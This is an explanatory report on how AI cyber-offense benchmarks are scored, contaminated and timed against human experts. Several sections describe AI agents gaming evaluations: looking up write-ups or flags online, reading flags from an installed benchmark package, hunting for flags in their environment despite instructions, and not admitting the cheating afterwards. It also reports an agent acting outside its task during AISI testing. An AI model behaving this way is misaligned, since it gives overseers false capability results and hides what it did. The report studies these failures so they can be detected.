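AISI used the 70-task subset to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which are available only through their developers. A developer can monitor a closed model, filter its answers and ban users who abuse it. These safeguards don't work reliably once the weights are public, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, before attackers get something similar without safeguards.

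Each model had five attempts at every task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged 6 to 10 months behind.

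Every open model still matched the same closed models when AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with a larger budget of 50 million tokens each. AISI ran this check because models differ in how well they use extra tokens. The results did change on a different type of test, AISI's simulated corporate network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

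In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reaches a similar figure using a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. The leading open model on the index, GLM-5.3, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that AISI has recorded. AISI says the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

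The open models were much cheaper to run. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

These are developers' list prices, and the real cost of an open model depends on who hosts it. At list price, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro more than 40 times for the cost of one Opus 4.5 run.

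### When the set-up changes the score

Any score depends partly on how the evaluator sets up the test. In the Cybench experiments by Zhang and colleagues, scores varied between scaffolds. The 3CB paper found that even small changes to the prompt or the environment changed the results a lot, so it counted only the best set-up for each model on each task. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do at its best, since a determined attacker would also try several set-ups. But with about ten runs per set-up, the best one may lead partly by luck, and a model tested with more set-ups has more chances to be lucky.

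Scores also depend on spending. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran current models three times on each of 39 Cybench tasks and stopped most models' runs once they had cost $2.10. They recorded the cost of each successful run, so they could also calculate the score under any lower cap. The agents had no information about their budget, so this calculation should give the same result as stopping them earlier.

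| Model | Success rate | Refused runs (of 117) | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | $1.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | $1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | – |

The cost per solved task is the total bill, including failed runs, divided by the average number of tasks solved. With a cap of $0.80 instead of $2.10, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have dropped from 86.4% to 76.1%. GPT-5.5 would have lost much less, because it found most of its flags cheaply. DeepSeek V4 Flash relied on long runs, with about 145 tool calls per run compared with 21 for GPT-5.5.

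Claude Opus 4.8's score in this table is lower than the 100% that the older Opus 4.6 scored in Anthropic's tests. This doesn't show that Claude became worse at hacking, because the tests used different task sets, tools and budgets. Kassianik and colleagues also find that Opus 4.8 had clear room to improve with more money.

The refusals are even more misleading. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% by succeeding in 110 of 117 runs, and it refused the other seven. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 11 runs and refused the remaining 106. GPT-5.6 Terra failed 40 runs, 39 of them because it refused. These three models' scores therefore depend almost entirely on how often their safeguards intervened. Sol might not have solved every task with its safeguards off, since the runs it didn't refuse may have been on easier tasks.

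Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused every run before issuing a command. Kassianik and colleagues point out that this score reflects a policy filter and is not evidence about the model's ability. Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards, was the strongest model in CryptanalysisBench. A score with safeguards on still shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model, provided nobody finds a way around the safeguards.

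Larger budgets help more with some kinds of security work than with others. Kassianik and colleagues also tested the models on a defensive exercise, reconstructing intrusions from a company's logs. Doubling the spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Choosing searches carefully mattered more in this exercise than the size of the budget.

### Credit for part of the way

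The scoring rule can also affect the results. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark that gives an agent credit for each stage of an attack. Its ten challenges, of low to moderate difficulty, come from the website HackMyVM. Each is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent typically has to break in and then gain control of "root", the account with full control.

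Al-Kaswan and colleagues turned a published solution to each challenge into a list of checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold. One language model summarises the log of the run, and another judges which checkpoints the agent reached. The researchers compared the judge's labels with those of human raters before relying on it. The marking happens after the run, so unlike Cybench's subtasks, it gives the agent no hints.

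The best of the ten models completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the root flag on any of the ten machines, so the usual all-or-nothing scoring would have left the researchers with almost nothing to compare. They set aside 20 harder challenges for the future.

The 2026 study found weak results on fairly easy machines, while other models were solving nearly all of Cybench, partly because of the models it tested. To keep the study affordable, Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. The challenges also involve longer chains of steps, and the agents did worst where they had to discover something unusual or adapt over a long stretch. The 35% therefore describes affordable models on one scaffold and can't be used to estimate what the best models could do.

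Partial credit can also misstate an agent's capability, because the checkpoints follow the one route in the published solution. An agent that found a shortcut could take over the machine and still miss several checkpoints. Partial credit can also reward an agent for completing the early steps even if it never poses a threat.

### What is lost at 100%

A score is best read as a minimum. If an agent captures a flag without cheating, the model can solve that task with that scaffold and budget, even if later attempts fail. A failure can have many causes, including a refusal, a badly chosen tool or too small a budget.

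People have nevertheless relied on low scores for reassurance. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues published their code and details of all their runs, partly because their tests "did not reveal significant risks". AISI now allows about 400 times as many tokens per attempt on its harder tasks as the agents in those tests had. The 2024 models might not have used such a budget well, but the experiment couldn't rule out that they would have.

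Once models reach the top of a benchmark, their scores no longer provide even this weak reassurance, and they can't be used to rank the models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 100% on Cybench, so the benchmark doesn't show the step to Mythos Preview, which AISI counts among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI's own results for the model suggest a similar but smaller discrepancy, with "continued improvement" on CTF challenges but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps.

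*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 US federal agencies had less than a month left to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, when the public tests had largely stopped working. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those tests useless. Slater has an interest in saying this because he sells such agents, but the Cybench results are consistent with his claim.

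Harder tests restore the differences between models for a while. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of the challenges in FrontierCyber, its suite of challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%. ExploitBench, one of the four tests that Anthropic singled out in September, can no longer measure improvement because GPT-6 Astra already scores 100% on it, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

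## What transcripts show about how agents found the flag

To learn how an agent got a flag, evaluators have to read the transcript, the log of everything the agent did on the task. AISI increasingly publishes transcript analyses alongside its scores, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) used transcripts to trace the origin of 1,056 flags and found that about 73% came from an attack on the target.

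### Where the flags came from

Milner and colleagues gave 240 challenges to three American models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2). The challenges came from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, a set of Hack The Box puzzles (HTB) and a small benchmark called CTFTiny. All the models ran in the same scaffold, with a spending limit of $3 per attempt.

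An AI judge labelled every action in each transcript with a technique and a stage of an attack, such as gathering information, analysing a weakness or exploiting it. The researchers then checked whether the agent's first real exploit of the target came before the flag first appeared. If it did, and the flag appeared on the target, they counted a genuine solve. If the flag appeared on the target without any exploit, they called it an "undemonstrated exploit". In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and human reviewers decided whether the model had worked it out, remembered it or guessed it.

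| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an attack on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Lay exposed, with no attack needed | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered from training or looked up elsewhere | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Exposed flags were almost nine times as common as remembered and looked-up ones. For example, the flag for Robust CBC, the hardest task in Cybench, was readable in this set-up. All six models captured it, but none carried out the intended attack. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that all six had solved a very hard cryptography problem.

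The results differed a lot between benchmarks. These figures are medians across the six models.

| Benchmark | Runs that found the flag | Share of those flags that followed an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| HTB | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

The low share for InterCode-CTF may partly reflect how easy its tasks are. Some only require the solver to run a supplied file, so there is nothing to attack. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on trivial challenges it can be hard to tell an exploit from a shortcut.

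Cybench's 36% is surprisingly low, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved more than three quarters of its tasks on a smaller budget in tests by Kassianik and colleagues. Technical faults may explain part of the difference. When a fault makes a task unsolvable, an agent can only get the correct flag through a shortcut. Milner and colleagues describe a Cybench run on the web task Back to the Past in which Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target. It instead found the flag in a write-up, a published explanation of the solution, in the contest organisers' public code repository.

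Counting only flags that followed an attack lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The order of the models changed too, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings (1 would mean an identical order). The choice of benchmark explained about 17 times as much of the variation between runs as chance would, while the choice of model explained less than chance would, so the change in order doesn't mean that some models are much more prone to shortcuts than others. The strict count also leaves out the 115 flags that models worked out by reasoning, many of which deserve credit.

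Different models often took different routes to the same flag. At least one model found the flag in 196 of the challenges. In 46% of these, models found the flag only after an attack, and in 40% they found it sometimes after an attack and sometimes without one. Removing a few bad tasks from a benchmark would therefore not stop models from finding flags without an attack.

### How far to trust the judges

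Milner and colleagues had two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge every transcript because a judge might favour models from its own developer. Opus 4.8 was also one of the six models tested, and most of the published figures use its labels, but the two judges gave similar results.

Security researchers then re-judged 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the undemonstrated exploits. If the researchers were right wherever they disagreed and the sample was typical, about 50 of the 770 genuine solves would no longer count as genuine and about 20 of the exposed flags would, lowering the share of genuine solves from 73% to about 70%. The sample is small, but errors of this size would not change the main result.

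The judges had no reference solutions, which is a less visible weakness. They inferred the exploit from what the agent did. The rule only requires the exploit to come before the flag, which does not show that the exploit produced the flag.

Simpler methods did much worse. One detector looked for suspicious keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the flags that followed an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so its alarms didn't help tell the two apart. The same command, such as listing the readable text inside a program, can be careful analysis in one run and a lucky shortcut in another.

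### How a published solution gets into a model

After a contest, players publish write-ups on blogs, code-sharing sites and CTFtime, a website that tracks contests. A write-up normally names the task, explains its weakness and shows how to exploit it, and may include the flag. AI developers train their models on large amounts of web text, which can include these write-ups. If an evaluator later gives the same task to a model trained on its write-up, the task's name, description or source code can prompt the model to recall the write-up.

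The model may recall the flag itself. In one InterCode-CTF run described by Milner and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was supposed to examine. It then called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag without running anything. The human reviewers found only nine remembered flags in the whole study.

A model can also recall the solution and carry it out. The agent then attacks the real target before the flag appears, so the run looks like a genuine solve. The same happens if the model has read about a nearly identical puzzle from another contest. The nine cases show that models rarely recited flags, but not how many of the 770 genuine solves relied on a remembered solution. Researchers have to change the tasks to find that out.

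### Rewritten tasks

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 Python tasks, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench, and rewrote the code so that it looked different but did the same thing. They produced 24 versions of each task, counting the original. In some versions they renamed all the variables and functions. In others they added misleading comments or code that never runs. They ran the most heavily altered versions through an obfuscator, which encrypts the text inside a program and compresses its code. They checked with a reference solution that every version could still be solved, then ran nine models in 13 configurations, five times on each version.

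| Change to the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscator | 28.4% |

Renaming hardly hurt the models' performance, which suggests they had not recognised the puzzles by familiar names. The larger drops further down the table seem to come from extra work. With all four additions, the agents made almost twice as many tool calls as on the originals, and 97.9% of all failures came from reaching the 200,000-token limit, while only 1.1% came from submitting wrong flags.

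The rewritten programs do the same thing as the originals, so their flags should be the same, and a model that remembered a flag could submit it no matter how scrambled the code was. The obfuscator results suggest that this rarely happened. Three of the 16 tasks only require running a file, and the agents solved these in nearly every version. The overall success rate of 28.4% therefore implies a rate of only about 12% on the other 13.

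These results are reassuring for easy tasks. Honarvar and colleagues chose puzzles that good models could already solve, because making an unsolved puzzle harder would have taught them little. The experiment therefore included no hard tasks whose trick the model could not find alone, which are the tasks where a remembered solution helps most.

### New tasks and live contests

A task written after a model's training data ends cannot be in that data. Fluri and colleagues relied on this when they tested models on the newly published attack on AIMer. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) used the same approach on a larger scale by entering agents in live contests. No write-ups exist during a live contest, so the agents can't look up the answer either.

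Lee and colleagues entered agents in five contests in 2025, running GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two scaffolds, and compared the results with those on 180 older tasks from NYU CTF Bench. Each agent had three attempts per task, with each attempt costing up to about $3. Because entering many agents could spoil a contest for the human teams, all the agents shared one team account, and a program passed on only the first correct flag for each task. Each task still appeared unsolved to an agent until that agent had solved it.

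| Model | Live contests | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.1% | 11.4% |

All three models did more than twice as well on the old tasks, which date from 2017 to 2023, before the models' training cutoffs. Contamination or a difference in difficulty could explain the gap. Lee and colleagues used CTFtime's contest weights to compare difficulty and found it broadly similar, though they call this a coarse measure and their results suggestive. The models ranked in the same order on old and new tasks, so contamination may distort comparisons between models less than it distorts their scores.

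In another test, Lee and colleagues told agents not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the task. The combined successes of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 49 in 360 attempts to 35. The researchers took the drop as a sign that the agents had been reusing known solutions. This is weak evidence, because a model can't reliably ignore what it has learned, and the instruction may also reduce its use of general security knowledge, which is a legitimate way to solve the task.

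No comparable live test settles the question for the late-2026 models. Even a live contest gives only one clean measurement, because write-ups start to appear after it ends.

### Agents that search for the answer

An agent with internet access can look up a write-up instead of remembering one. When Lee and colleagues added web search to one of their scaffolds, its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in eight it used a write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contains all the flags, and read the flag there.

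In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 newer models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. They gave the agents web search and ran each task under three sets of instructions. The baseline had no rule about cheating. The standard version told agents to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to search for the flag or solution. The severe version listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

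| Instructions | Tasks on which agents tried to cheat | Passes | Passes with signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 210 | 78 |
| Standard | 18.6% | 204 | 30 |
| Severe | 8.5% | 185 | 11 |

In the baseline, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Stricter instructions reduced cheating a lot, but some agents then switched from searching the web to looking for the flag in their own test environment. The standard row covers only 21 models because one model's runs were invalid.

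Other audits found much lower rates. Part of the reason is that they counted different things.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test logs at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI's rates come from The Decoder's article *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Audit | What it counted | Rate |
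|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench runs that succeeded through cheating | At least 0.3% |
| Milner and colleagues | Flags remembered or looked up | 1.6% |
| AISI | Runs with any attempt to cheat, by model | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes with any sign of cheating, with no rule against it | 37.1% |

The 37.1% includes agents that searched for a write-up, found nothing useful and then solved the task properly. The agents also had a search tool and were never told what was off limits. The figure shows what can happen when an evaluator takes no precautions, and subtracting 37% from every published score would be a mistake. Still, Kouremetis and colleagues point out that Anthropic computed Claude Opus 4.6's near-perfect Cybench result from raw passes, without auditing the transcripts.

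AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff manually review transcripts before the institute publishes capability results, and that to the institute's knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. For the cheating study, AISI also used a language model to monitor whole runs, and it treats the resulting rates as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* says that its reviewing models use a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count.

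Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for reading its transcript. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Internet access also enabled the July 2026 incident at AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its testing, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

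### Which solves count as evidence

Banning all searches would make the test less realistic, because experts routinely look things up. Lee and colleagues note that human players typically begin by searching for the type of weakness, known techniques and similar cases. Kouremetis and colleagues allow searches for documentation or for a general attack on a type of encryption, and count only searches for flags and solutions to the task as cheating.

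An agent that looks up a technique still has to apply it to the target, while an agent that finds a write-up for the same puzzle has little left to do. The colliding pairs used to solve Diffecient are closer to a technique, since they work against any program that uses the same hash function in the same way.

A flag that the model works out in its reasoning should usually count, because in cryptography and reverse engineering the reasoning can be the whole task. Exposed flags are harder to classify. Real intruders look for unprotected secrets, so finding one is a relevant skill, but it is not evidence that the agent could have carried out the attack the task was meant to test.

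An agent that cheated on a task may still have been able to solve it honestly. In the baseline runs by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but only eight without signs of cheating. Under the standard instructions it passed 20, all of them cleanly. Its clean score in the baseline therefore greatly understated its ability, while its raw score was about right. GPT-5.4 similarly went from two clean solves to nine. Other models did need the shortcuts. Grok 4.20 passed five tasks in the baseline but managed only one clean solve under the severe instructions. An evaluator can tell whether a model needed a shortcut only by closing it off and running the task again.

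## How long would an expert take? Timed baselines and estimates

A genuine solve is better evidence of ability if the task was hard, so evaluators need a measure of difficulty. Contest points and years of experience are rough measures that differ between benchmarks. Many evaluators now instead use the time a skilled person would need to complete the task. An hour is the same unit in every benchmark, and it remains meaningful after models score 100%.

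How long a task takes people also predicts fairly well whether models can solve it. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to both people and models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, and that human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard.

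Only some of the published times come from timing a person as they worked on the task. The others are winning times from contests, experts' estimates, or estimates that a researcher made with the help of a language model.

### Timing people on the task

A human baseline is a time measured under controlled conditions. For its 2025 study, METR used contractors who had an average of about five years' relevant experience and worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for solving a task and for solving it faster than the other contractors. It discarded failed attempts and attempts in which a contractor used forbidden AI tools.

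METR then combined the successful times for each task into a geometric mean, which multiplies n times together and takes the nth root:

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. In a geometric mean, taking twice as long as usual and taking half as long cancel out, so one very slow person has less influence on the result. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times on a task tend to vary by multiples, and because it predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average.

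*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically collected about four human attempts per task. Only successful attempts count, so the time for a hard task may come from one or two people.

The recorded times also include more than the work itself. METR staff watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port.

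Familiarity with the system can matter even more. Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to fix real problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer 5. METR's human times therefore apply to skilled people who are new to the problem. A CTF player fits that description, seeing the target for the first time, but an intruder who has studied a company's network for weeks is more like the maintainer.

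### First-solve times

Contests also give evaluators a free measure of how long people take to solve a task, the first-solve time, which Cybench uses. If ten people solve a task in 1 hour, 2 hours and so on up to 10, the first-solve time is 1 hour, but the geometric mean of all ten times is about 4.5 hours.

The gap tends to grow with the size of the contest, because each additional team is another chance for a very fast solve. Two equally hard tasks can have different first-solve times just because one contest drew 4,000 teams and the other 200. Teams can also split the work on a task, which shortens the time further.

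First-solve times can also overstate how long a task takes. A team may solve the puzzles one after another, so its time on a late puzzle can include hours spent on earlier ones. Diffecient, the MurmurHash3 task in Cybench, has a first-solve time of about 7.5 hours, but nobody timed an individual working on it. The first team to solve it might have worked on it from the start, or opened it after six hours and finished in 90 minutes.

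The company Hack The Box uses a measure that avoids some of these problems. It times each participant from when they first download a challenge's files or start its server until they submit the flag, then takes the median. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, adopted this measure for Cyber Apocalypse, a Hack The Box contest with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams.

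The median describes a typical solver rather than the fastest one, and the measured time excludes the period before anyone opened the task. But the contest ran from 21 to 26 March, so a player who opened a file in the evening and solved it the next morning could have the whole night counted in their time.

Anyone could enter, and players ranged from casual participants to professionals, so the researchers had to decide whom to count as an expert. They repeated their calculation with different shares of the top human teams. The resulting estimates of AI ability had a similar order of magnitude, but could still differ severalfold.

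### Estimates by experts

When nobody has solved a task under timed conditions, evaluators can ask an expert to estimate how long it would take. METR's estimators drew mainly on the length of quality-check runs and the time people had taken on similar tasks. In a quality-check run, somebody worked through the task to test it but did not follow the strict rules for a baseline. An estimate of this kind is better than a guess from the task description, but its accuracy depends on how similar the other tasks are.

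Google used a more elaborate procedure for whole cyberattacks, described in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). Ten of the company's offensive-security experts estimated the effort needed to repeat thirteen notable past attacks. The researchers split the attacks into phases, and each expert gave a range of working days for every phase of two attacks. All the experts had to assume that a cyber expert of median skill at Google would do the work without AI tools.

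A second expert then reviewed the figures. When two experts had estimated the same attack, each could read the other's reasoning and revise their own figures.

Specifying the imaginary attacker's skill level removes one source of disagreement, since otherwise one expert might picture a beginner and another a top expert. Breaking the attack into phases makes it harder to forget a slow step. Peer review can catch individual mistakes, but it may not correct an error all the experts share, such as forgetting how long they spend on dead ends.

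### Estimates made with AI help

The software engineer Sean Peters combined five task sets, with 552 tasks in total, for a study of hacking ability, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025). Peters used a language model to fill in most of the missing task times.

| Task set | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (very short command-line tasks) | 200 | Estimates, based on a subset that Peters completed by hand |
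| NL2Bash (turning instructions into commands) | 162 | AI-assisted estimates |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | AI-assisted estimates |
| NYU CTF Bench (a selection) | 50 | AI-assisted estimates |
| Cybench | 40 | First-solve times |

For the AI-assisted sets, Peters estimated times for some tasks by hand, asked Claude 4 Opus to estimate some of the others using those as examples, reviewed the answers, and repeated the process. This covered 312 tasks, more than half of the total. Only the 40 Cybench times came from an outside record.

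Peters also used Cybench tasks as reference points for estimating times in the other two CTF sets, which may have spread the bias in first-solve times to those sets. If a task that takes a typical expert 4.5 hours has a first-solve time of 1 hour, an estimator who correctly judges a second task to be equally hard will also give it 1 hour, which is too low by the same factor. When a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that first-solve times do not describe a typical expert, Peters agreed and added that this could be a major reason why the models' time horizons, a measure of ability based on human times, were much lower than in METR's study.

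Peters wanted to use real submission times from old contests, but most of the contest websites were gone or inaccessible, and the researchers behind the CTF datasets did not reply. Peters's hobby project also lacked the resources to measure baselines. Peters, who is not a security professional, relied more on the AI as the tasks became longer and more complex, so the human check was weakest on the tasks where an estimate could be off by many hours.

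*BRIDGE* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to estimate how many minutes an experienced security specialist, working alone and without AI, would need for a Cybench task. The prompt includes reference points, such as 5 to 10 hours for expert challenges with complex chains of attack, and a warning that CTF tasks often contain time-consuming dead ends.

The warning is sensible because a model may have learned about these puzzles from write-ups, which usually present the route that worked. That route can look short in hindsight. The solution to Diffecient takes hardly any code, so a model that judged the task by its solution could easily estimate that it takes half an hour.

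### How much each study measured

The main studies differ greatly in how many of their human times they measured.

| Task set | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | 169 | 148 from baselines, 21 estimated |
| METR, 2026 | 228 | 71% from baselines, 29% estimated |
| AISI's narrow tasks | About 96 | Over a third from baselines, the rest estimated by experts |
| Peters, 2025 | 552 | 40 first-solve times, 200 estimates, 312 AI-assisted estimates |

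METR's 2025 totals make its task times look better measured than they are. METR estimated more than a fifth of the times in HCAST, a set of software tasks that includes cybersecurity. HCAST contains all 21 of the estimated tasks but only 76 of the 148 with baselines. Another 66 are single-step questions that take seconds, such as picking out which file is likely to contain a password, and METR's own employees answered them. The remaining six are machine-learning research tasks whose length METR fixed at eight hours in advance, so it measured people's scores rather than their times.

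In the larger 2026 set, long tasks are more likely than shorter ones to have estimated times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 account for roughly 40% of all the estimates in the set. Among the shorter tasks, about a fifth of the times are estimates. METR acknowledges substantial uncertainty in its human times in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

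AISI has the same difficulty. It has only a few human baselines for its six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which is 12 hours. These tasks used to matter little because models rarely solved them, but their human times, which are the least certain, now matter most for judging the best models. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

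Peters's next study, planned with Jack Payne, brought in security professionals. The two planned to pay an expert to estimate how long tasks would take, and to compare the estimates with first-solve times where possible. The project grew into work by Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Its early 2026 recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered professionals paid work on tasks matched to their skills, to provide real-world data on how long the tasks take.

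The study used ten experts and 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Professional judgement is a clear improvement on the first study, in which a software engineer reviewed a language model's guesses. But ten people can't easily time that many tasks, because each would have to solve about 29 to provide one time per task, and about 116 to match METR's usual four attempts.

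### Why so many baselines are missing

Each baseline requires a person who has the right skills and has not seen the task before. An expert in web attacks may be a beginner at breaking ciphers. To time a person on Irregular's Spell Bound challenge, for example, an evaluator would need somebody who can recognise a disguised Pell curve and get the number field sieve to work. The same expert cannot provide a second measurement on a task, because they already know the answer.

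Baselines are also expensive. METR's 2025 study used more than 800 baseline attempts, which took 2,529 hours. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the study's authors wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselines, excluding infrastructure and payments for creating tasks, and had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. The author wished that every task had a baseline, but expected METR to move to a different way of assessing safety before that happened.

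Much of this money goes to attempts that fail. On the longer tasks in the 2025 study, METR got 286 successes from between 454 and 558 attempts (the paper gives several totals), a success rate of 51% to 63%. Some people lacked the expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps boredom or an interruption. Most attempts also effectively ended at eight hours, according to the HCAST contributor. A task that takes a good specialist two working days would therefore rarely get a baseline.

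### Cut-offs, dropped attempts and pay

A time limit also affects the times METR does measure. The contributor illustrates this with two imaginary tasks. The first takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours, with every time in that range equally likely, and the second takes them anywhere from 1 to 100 hours. Only people who finish within eight hours produce a baseline, so the baseline times for the two tasks look the same.

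| | Task of 1–10 hours | Task of 1–100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean with no time limit | 4.8 hours | 39 hours |
| Share of people who finish within 8 hours | 78% | 7% |
| Geometric mean for those who finish | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours |

The limit makes the first task look slightly shorter than it is, and the second look almost ten times shorter. A high failure rate is a sign of this problem. With four attempts, the second task has only about a 25% chance of any success, so it would usually get an estimate instead of a measured time. METR can also reject a measured time based on too few successes, as Nguyen and Fithian note. But if a lucky or unusually fast person finishes and METR keeps the result, the dataset will contain a 39-hour task labelled as a 4-hour one.

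People who give up early cause a similar bias, and METR's pay scheme encouraged them to. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that contractors could earn more by guessing quickly or dropping a hard task for one where they expected to do better. The people who stay with a task and solve it are likely to be those who find it easiest. The bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the contractors succeeded.

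Kwa and colleagues counted only successful attempts, partly because working out how the chance of success rises with time would have taken many more attempts per task than they could collect. They also wanted to exclude failures from causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom. They accept that this method makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes models look less capable.

Pay can also increase reported times. The HCAST contributor had to recruit and manage a tester for the task, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. Nobody completed a proper baseline for this task, so METR based its estimate mainly on the reported hours. The contributor says both of them were honest, but remains uneasy about an arrangement that rewards exaggeration.

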